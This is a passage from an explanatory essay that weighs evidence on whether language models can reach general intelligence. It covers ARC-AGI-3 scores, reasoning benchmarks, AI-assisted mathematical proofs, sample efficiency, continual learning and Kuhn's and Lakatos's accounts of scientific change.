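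Astra's two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different ways of handling memory. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI's own setup, which produced the higher score, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in this setup even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold gain.

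The higher figure is still legitimate. ARC Prize says the provider's harness gives the model no knowledge about the games but lets it keep its own train of thought, as a human player does. The 62.7% figure is better for ranking models, while 99.9% is closer to what someone using Astra with OpenAI's software would get.

Astra appears, from its notes, to have worked out the rules instead of recalling them. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened. That is close to LeCun's definition of a world model, at least for a small world with exact rules.

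ARC Prize keeps the scored games private, so Astra can't simply have memorised their solutions. But a developer could study the public games and build thousands like them, and outsiders can't tell how much of that OpenAI did.

ARC Prize sees a step change in ability and "meaningful progress towards generalization" in the Astra results, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Chollet reviewed the foundation's account before publication. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Passing the test is necessary under this definition but far from sufficient, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people learn to do.

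Chollet was right that larger models trained only to predict text would not solve his puzzles. His broader view that language models are a detour is harder to defend, because every high score in the table came from a system built on one. He could reply that proposing rules and testing them is a form of program search, the approach he had long recommended, but developers added it to current methods while keeping the transformer and pretraining.

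### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to find where written reasoning fails in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time, including the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. A program checked every move. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3.

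On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Both kinds failed every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Towers of Hanoi hardly helped. The team concluded that reasoning models have the same basic limits as ordinary ones and only fail later, on harder puzzles.

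The best-known reply is Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects that the study marked models down for failing river puzzles that had no solution, and that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than a model could produce. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At about ten tokens per move, that is about 330,000 tokens, while the study allowed 64,000. Models that could not list all these moves could still write a short program to produce them.

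The comment doesn't explain why the models were already failing at ten disks, where the solution has 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and would have fitted easily. Compounding errors could explain it, since even a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would usually make at least one mistake in 1,023 moves. We would expect accuracy to drop to zero even if a model has learned the method but sometimes makes mistakes, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model can't reason.

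If slips are the cause, models should collapse only on larger puzzles as they become more reliable, and later results suggest that this has happened. In Sinha and colleagues' simpler adding task, GPT-5 managed about as many steps in a single turn as the 11-disk puzzle requires. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the 20-disk puzzle, though its designers had split the puzzle into single moves and added voting. The Apple study is therefore good evidence that models were fragile in early 2025, but weak evidence of a permanent limit. It still shows a difference between these models and conventional programs, which can follow a rule a million times without voting.

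### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Reinforcement learning can only reward a success that the model happens to produce. So it might teach new abilities, or it might only make a model use more reliably what it had already learned from text. Researchers have tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

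pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves one in 5% of attempts and the other in 1%, so its average pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 3%. After training, it solves the easier problem in 90% of attempts and the harder one in none, which raises the average to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve the easier one and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, for an average pass@256 of 96%. Training lowers that average to 50%, because the model no longer ever solves the harder problem.

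Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, across several families of models and several kinds of problem. The trained models solved more problems when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The original models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, however, did add new patterns of reasoning.

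One possible reply was that the training runs had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics problems, where it was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its original abilities, by controlling which problems it is trained on and when.

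The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A transformer gives every possible token some probability above zero, so in principle the original model could produce any text, but it might need impractically many attempts. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. If training on one-step problems first raises the rate to 90% per step, the model solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time. The original model could already produce each step, but for any practical purpose the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

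Yue and colleagues' result therefore applies to a particular way of training, on problems the model can already sometimes solve. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never extend the range of problems a model can solve. Nobody outside the companies has run the same comparison on the largest models of 2026. Doing so would need the original weights and a great deal of computation.

### Problems that nobody had solved

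In mathematics, researchers can test novelty more directly by giving models problems with unpublished solutions. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark uses unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on this set and then solved the last problem that no model had yet solved.

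Those problems had known answers, however. Open problems are much harder. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, contains 68 of them, and AI solved two in a run with a fixed budget. That is a low rate, but solving a problem that specialists have not solved is a different kind of achievement from scoring well on a test.

AI models have also solved well-known open problems. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly distance 1 apart. For example, the corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs. Erdős believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for the flow of fluids can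 break down. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them in less than a day. A wrong sign had invalidated the main argument of one, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that the company revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a computer-checked proof.

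Such checks use Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but also expects some errors, which may be serious.

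Sutherland has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If there were 5,000, the success rate would be about 7%. Without the list, nobody can tell whether the successes are a fair sample of open mathematics or come mainly from areas that suit the model.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude is better established, even though its 17 million lines of Lean code are more than any person could read. Volunteers spent a day checking it and declared full confidence in the result. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Lean could accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, so the volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They also ran the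 proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

### Recombination and new ideas

Language models can answer questions that are not close to ones with known answers, as the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. The problem had been open since 1859, and no training text contained a proof. This refutes one reading of the claim, common among critics, that language models can only recombine what people have written. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050.

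A milder version of the claim is that models combine existing ideas in new ways but don't invent new ones. One of OpenAI's October results, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, fits this description well. Under the Riemann hypothesis, certain solutions of an equation all lie on a single line. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis only keeps them out of part of the surrounding strip. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof uses, calls the proof a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected that any proof would.

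That is recombination, but it produced a result that specialists had thought out of its reach. This undermines the argument that models will miss the achievements that matter most because they "only" recombine. Much of the best human mathematics also consists of unexpected links between known ideas. If models can find such links where experts could not, they may get a long way before a lack of new concepts stops them.

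There is also some evidence that these systems can produce new ideas. Anthropic announced in August that a research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, an authority on prime numbers at the University of Oxford, said that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea" and that the AI's result seemed to provide one, TechSpot reports. This was one expert's early judgement.

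It is harder to say whose ideas these are. Alpöge built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found a replacement for a step that fails with whole numbers, and that Claude worked out the details that made it work. He credits Claude with the crucial steps. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. So this proof is not evidence that a model could have done the work alone.

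OpenAI states in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that AI generated the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts and helped to formalise the proofs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had also been working on the Navier-Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies. Scientific American (2026) remarked that the origins of an AI's mathematical ideas are notoriously hard to trace. Even if borrowing explains one result, it could hardly explain hundreds of results across many fields.

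In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to calling the Riemann result a proof, arguing that a proof should give people insight and that this one has given them none. Alpöge himself warned that his account of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense". The lack of insight doesn't count against the truth of the theorem or the novelty of the solution, but it does matter to Deutsch's claim that general intelligence consists in creating explanations. Nobody understands the 17 million lines of code, so they don't yet explain anything to anyone. The quasi-Riemann proof comes closer to being an explanation, since specialists have been able to work through it.

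It is less clear than it was a few months ago who chooses the problems. According to Infobae, mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October release were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what Deutsch requires, though posing a question is not the same as having a reason to care about it.

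### Research without a checker

A program can check whether a proof is valid. Most research has no such test, and the evidence that AI systems can solve unfamiliar problems there is much weaker. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is over how much of the discovery was Claude's, which a laboratory test can't settle because it can only confirm what an enzyme does.

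Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided leaked answers by testing AI agents on the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time, and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The papers' authors, who knew the subject and had their own answers, rejected both attempts. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

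Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge work too harshly when it approaches their question differently. Both models also predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, a lack of technical skill probably doesn't explain the agents' failure, since they could write and run the experiments. The work also required deciding which experiments would answer the question and whether the results did. Reinforcement learning helps least with such decisions because no program can score them.

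## Can they learn from little experience, and go on learning after training?

A new research assistant often chooses the wrong experiments at first, then improves over a few months as colleagues explain the mistakes. Critics doubt that today's models can improve in this way. They point out that models have low sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. Models also lack continual learning, since their weights stop changing when training ends.

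### A person's words and a model's tokens

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. At that rate, a 20-year-old has heard about 150 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so this is about 27 trillion words, or 180,000 times as many as the 20-year-old has heard. Reading for two hours a day at 250 words per minute, from the age of 8, would add about 130 million words to the 20-year-old's total and still leave a ratio of nearly 100,000.

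The ratio overstates the difference in one respect, because the model and the 20-year-old have not learned the same things. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, and it contains more facts than anyone could remember. Learning English grammar takes far less text. In the first BabyLM contest, held in 2023, the best entries trained on at most 100 million words and scored higher on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions. But those entries went through their text many times, while a child hears most sentences once.

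A child also learns by looking and touching. LeCun compared bytes instead of words and estimated that a child's eyes take in between about 1 and 60 times as much data as a model's training text contains, depending on his assumptions. Sight may help explain how a toddler learns the word "dog" from a few examples, but it explains much less about how a teenager learns algebra.

Evolution may have done some of the training in advance. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Sutskever told Patel that he finds this plausible for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his life at home. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this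 as a sign that people might "have just better machine learning, period".

The size of the genome partly supports him. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so the instructions for the whole body take up about 750 megabytes, or about half a per cent of the size of Chinchilla's weights. That is too little space for a library's worth of knowledge, but it could hold a very good method of learning, and mathematics may draw on older abilities such as judging quantities. Evolution may therefore explain why people learn so efficiently, but engineers would still have to find out what evolved.

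The gap varies from task to task. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program needed about 38 days of play per game to learn a set of Atari video games. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero did about as well after two hours per game. Its median result across 26 games, measured against a human reference score for each, was slightly better than the human one. It learned to predict how each game would respond and used those predictions to plan its moves.

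Language models can also learn a lot from a few examples in their context, without changing their weights. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many actions as the median person took. The games are simple and OpenAI may have trained the model on similar ones, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models always need more experience than people. The case that models need much more experience than people is strongest for learning that requires changing the weights.

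### Sutskever's case for research over scaling

Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points this out, it brings back the first. Yet the same model does very well on difficult programming tests.

Sutskever explained this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose tasks for reinforcement learning with well-known benchmarks in mind, often without meaning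 to. This could lead a model to score higher on those benchmarks than its general ability would suggest.

Sutskever concluded that the years from about 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that the field now had to return to research. He said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. Many readers took this to mean that progress was about to stop. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified three days later that scaling would keep producing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

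The clarified version fits what has happened since. Although scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the same rate, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project but not the research itself. These failures don't prove his diagnosis, because a model might also fail at research if developers had given it little practice at it.

Sutskever named one partial remedy, a value function, which estimates during a task how well it is going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and training applies that one score to all of them. A value function can signal a mistake earlier, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. He compared human emotions to a value function and mentioned a man who lost his emotions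 through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

Sutskever says, though, that a value function would only make learning faster. He believes a more basic principle of learning remains to be found and says he has ideas about it, but he won't discuss them in public, so outsiders can't test the most important part of his argument. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported expectations that his company would soon release a model whose weights change while it reads a document. The launch date came from an investor and the technical claim from unnamed experts. Sutskever himself said nothing.

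### Sutton's case for learning from consequences

Sutton's objection would apply even to a model that learned quickly. In *Richard Sutton*, their September 2025 conversation, he told Patel that a language model learns what a person said in a given situation and is then supposed to do the same. He argued that imitation gives the model no goal, and that without a goal no answer is better than another, so the model can't improve by trying things. In contrast, an agent trained by reward can check whether an action worked, and one that predicts the weather can wait to see whether it rains.

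He added that a language model is never surprised in any way that matters. When asked, it can sensibly predict a user's reply, but if the user then says something quite different, the model's weights don't change.

Patel replied that imitation could provide a starting point. A model trained on text solves some problems correctly, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes, as it did for the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of a step can be calculated, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He also expects researchers who start from human knowledge to become attached to it and lose to those who don't, as happened in the cases described in "The Bitter Lesson".

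They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He is betting that the abilities we share with squirrels are the difficult part of intelligence. Language models are awkward evidence for this, since they learned to write essays before any robot could move like a squirrel.

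Sutton's point about goals is correct for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning, which is also part of how today's models are trained. During reinforcement learning, a programming agent may change a file, run the tests, read the error messages and receive a reward if the program works. It has a goal, acts and observes the consequences. This method also works where the right answer can't be calculated. The software company Cursor retrains the model that suggests code in its editor based on whether users accept the suggestions. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

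By 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, now his business partner, were emphasizing learning after training more. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was over not letting models learn afterwards. Sutton called language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" and said they cover perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

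They base the need for lifelong learning on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. For the same reason, Sutton considers it a "big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, which companies generate to supplement human text. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. Engineers would have to understand the problem themselves before they could simulate the drone's training, but not if it learned from its own flights. One host objected that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation with good results. Javed replied that these companies need large teams of engineers to keep correcting the simulators.

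Sutton overstated the case when he said that no system in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. EfficientZero does both, as did MuZero, the earlier program from DeepMind that it builds on. Javed narrowed the claim to planning with concepts that the system has discovered for itself, such as taking a flight to another city. EfficientZero and MuZero do not clearly refute this narrower claim, because they plan one move at a time.

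### How new learning destroys old

A developer could let a model adjust its weights after every conversation, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones.

Training a program on a new task can make it forget an old one. For example, a program might estimate how many days a parcel will take by adding up a weight for each of the parcel's features. It first learns from express parcels going abroad, which take 2 days. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, to 1 for "abroad" and 1 for "express", which gives the right estimate. Next it learns only from ordinary parcels going abroad, which take 3 days. Training raises the weight for "abroad" to 3 and leaves the weight for "express" at 1, because none of these parcels is express. The program now estimates 3 + 1 = 4 days for an express parcel going abroad, instead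 of the correct 2.

The program could have learned both tasks. Weights of 3 for "abroad" and −1 for "express" give 3 days for ordinary parcels and 2 for express ones, and training on a mixture of the two would have found those weights. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly stopped getting the first set right.

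One defence against forgetting is to keep mixing old examples with the new. This works, but a model trained on trillions of tokens has a great many old examples to revisit. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, as James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did in 2017. If the parcel program gives equal importance to keeping its old weights and to being right about the new parcels, training stops with "abroad" at 2. The program then predicts 2 days for ordinary parcels and 3 for express ones, and both estimates are wrong by a day. Large networks have more weights that old tasks hardly use, so the compromise harms them less, but protecting old knowledge still tends to hinder new learning.

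Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights barely changed with each new example. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps replacing a few little-used units with fresh random ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested continual backpropagation in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They trained ordinary networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, and continual backpropagation prevented the decline. But the networks were losing their ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting. Sutton and Javed have yet to show that the combination works in a large language model, and Javed thinks developers would have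 to train one from scratch to find out.

Companies also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. They can serve millions of users from copies of one model, which would be much harder if each user's copy changed in its own way. They can also test a model before release and be fairly sure customers will get the same one. A model that learned from its users could learn false or dangerous things from some of them.

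### What developers use instead

The simplest substitute for learning after training is to put new information in the model's context. An assistant that reads a company's style guide can follow it at once. But attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Context windows are also limited in size. An employee who reads and hears 30,000 words on each of 250 working days takes in about 10 million tokens a year, ten times what a window of a million tokens can hold. When the session ends, the model loses whatever it worked out.

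A harness can have the model write notes for later sessions. But the model has to choose what to record before it gets the next task, and skills are hard to write down. A beginner given a violinist's detailed notes would still be unable to play. GPT-6 Astra's much lower ARC-AGI-3 score with notes alone suggests that notes lose something even for facts and plans.

Retrieval lets a system store far more. The software turns passages into vectors, compares them with the vector of a question, and puts the closest matches in the context. If a customer asks about a refund, it can find the refund policy among a million documents. Retrieval is less suited to finding a pattern that no single document states. If 3,000 complaints each mention a small delay on a Tuesday, a manager who had dealt with them all might notice that the Tuesday shift is short-staffed, but a search that returns the 20 most similar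 complaints may never reveal it.

Periodic retraining does change the weights. Companies release new versions of their models with more recent knowledge, and Cursor's system does so often. Javed points out that Cursor gathers data from many users before each update, which avoids the damage that a single example can do. But pooling data is a poor way to teach a model something only one person needs, because everyone else's data outweighs that person's.

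### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training adjusts some of a model's weights to the text or problem it is working on. The ARC-AGI competitors who retrained a small model on each puzzle used a version of this method. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried it on a model with 8 billion weights, which scored 53% on a public set of the puzzles, up to six times its score without the extra training. But they trained a separate adjustment for each puzzle, so nothing the model learned from one puzzle carried over to the next.

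Another version learns as it reads. The model predicts the next part of a long document, compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts some of its weights to reduce the error, as in pretraining. The document's content gradually moves into the weights, so the model no longer has to attend to all the earlier tokens. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported results for a model with 3 billion weights, whose starting values they had trained so that these adjustments would help. The model benefited as much from longer texts as a standard transformer did and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, presumably because compressing a text into the weights preserves the gist better than the wording.

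In Nested Learning (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google try to make such learning last by dividing part of a network into blocks that update at different speeds. Suppose one block updates after every 10 tokens and another after every 10,000. The fast block can pick up the name of a character in the current scene. The slow block changes so rarely that a single odd sentence hardly affects it, and it can preserve what the fast block has overwritten. Their test model, Hope, predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of what Alibaba used for Qwen3.

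In November 2026, researchers reported that models can also edit weights directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes work by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators, in which GPT-6 Astra repaired a known fault in a small language model. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who was not involved, thinks Astra probably succeeded only because it had trained on accounts of similar experiments by people.

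Two weeks later, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and their co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights and to graded answers on practice problems in mathematics. In eight sessions under their main procedure, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller versions either made no edits or made edits that damaged them. As The Rio Times notes, each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another as continual learning requires. Nobody is known to have repeated the result.

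These methods show that fixed weights are a design choice, but no one has published results for them at the size of a leading model. The experiments were also too short to test whether a large model could learn this way for a year without losing what it had already learned.

### Could broad training make this unnecessary?

Some people at the leading companies expect the current approach to succeed anyway. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". He pointed to upcoming, better models but didn't say specifically how to solve the problem of lasting learning.

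In July 2025, Dario Amodei had told the same interviewer that a model without continual learning was like a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who can't absorb anything new, and that ten million such biologists would still make many breakthroughs. He also thought that companies could extend the context to 100 million words, which he estimated was roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. With standard attention, a context that long would require nearly 18,000 times as many comparisons as one of a million tokens, so it would depend on ways of handling long texts with less computation, such as those Tandon and colleagues are trying to develop.

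The best evidence for this view is how much learning within the context has improved. Models used to manage only tasks of a few minutes. Now they complete software tasks that take people many hours, and their weights don't change during the task. If training covers nearly every kind of work, learning a new job may require only some documents and a few corrections, which might fit in the context.

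Sutton would answer that training can't cover everything, because much of what an employee learns is new or private. No training text describes how one hospital's surgeons like their instruments laid out, or what has changed since the model was trained. A model can read about such things if somebody has written them down. Sutskever similarly says that a human being is not an AGI by the usual standard, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He would rather build "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

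The two sides may be describing different kinds of work. When a system is proving a theorem or repairing software, most of what it needs is in its training or in the files it has been given, so fixed weights may not limit it much. But in a job where this year's decisions depend on what went wrong last year, the system needs either a way to learn from experience or a record good enough to replace that experience.

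## What would count as a new paradigm?

If a company released a language model that rewrote its weights after every conversation, some researchers would call it an improved version of today's systems, and others the first of a new kind. If that model then reached AGI, the two groups would disagree about whether today's methods had been enough. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos each offered a way to tell a new approach from an extension of an old one, though both were thinking mainly of the natural sciences.

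### Kuhn's paradigms

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, which is above all an achievement they admire and copy. It shows them which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Most research extends the paradigm to new cases, which Kuhn called normal science. Scientists tend to set aside results that don't fit, but if enough serious ones pile up, the field enters a crisis and may adopt a new paradigm.

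Many 18th-century chemists, for example, thought that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. But metals gain weight when they burn, so some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Antoine Lavoisier proposed instead that the metals take up a gas, oxygen. Kuhn thought that such a change also affects which questions matter and what counts as a good answer, so the two sides partly misunderstand each other. He added that a new paradigm may solve fewer problems than the old one at first, so its early supporters have to judge it by what they expect it to solve later.

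In *The Transformer Paradigm*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) call the transformer a paradigm in a limited sense. The design was successful enough for other researchers to copy and left them plenty to work on. Giunti and Garavaglia also think it introduced a new principle, because attention builds some of its operations from the text. In the earlier example of "the cat sat", the model calculated the attention shares from the words rather than storing them in its weights.

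They illustrate this with a Turing test, in which people chatted with a human and a machine and had to say which was which. GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73% of conversations with a 187-word prompt specifying a personality and writing style. With the same weights but only a 21-word instruction to seem human, it passed in 36%. The prompt had a large effect, but this doesn't establish a new principle, since an older network's output also depends on its input. Giunti and Garavaglia acknowledge that some earlier designs also generated weights from the input.

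Kuhn's account of crises fits AI less well. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers use the same tests to measure their systems and to improve them. A chemist can't change the fact that metals gain weight when they burn, but a developer whose model fails a test can train it on similar problems until it passes. A failure with a deep cause may therefore disappear from the scores before researchers worry about it.

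### Lakatos's test

Lakatos proposed in 1970 judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, by how it deals with failure. Every programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. A change is progress if it also predicts something new and the prediction comes true. If the changes only explain away failures, the programme is degenerating.

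Uranus, for example, strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that place. Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, so in 1859 he proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed that it existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier made the same kind of change both times, and only the results showed which one was progress.

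By this test, scaling has had real successes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than 1/10,000 of the computation. Reasoning training was partly a response to failure, since larger models kept getting multi-step problems wrong. But OpenAI's charts for o1 also implied that more of the same training would bring further gains, and o3 confirmed this within months. People who think that notes and longer contexts can replace lasting learning would need to make similar forecasts, such as naming a job that a model with fixed weights should be able to learn by a certain date.

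The critics' predictions should be checked in the same way. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. Marcus's prediction that scaling won't lead to AGI can't be refuted until AGI arrives, but his predictions that models will fail at particular tasks can be tested sooner.

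Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he set no deadline for abandoning one. Neural networks, for example, looked like a failure to many researchers in the 1970s but later recovered. A company can therefore use his test to judge how a programme has done so far, but not to decide when to stop investing in it.

### Where Google DeepMind draws the line

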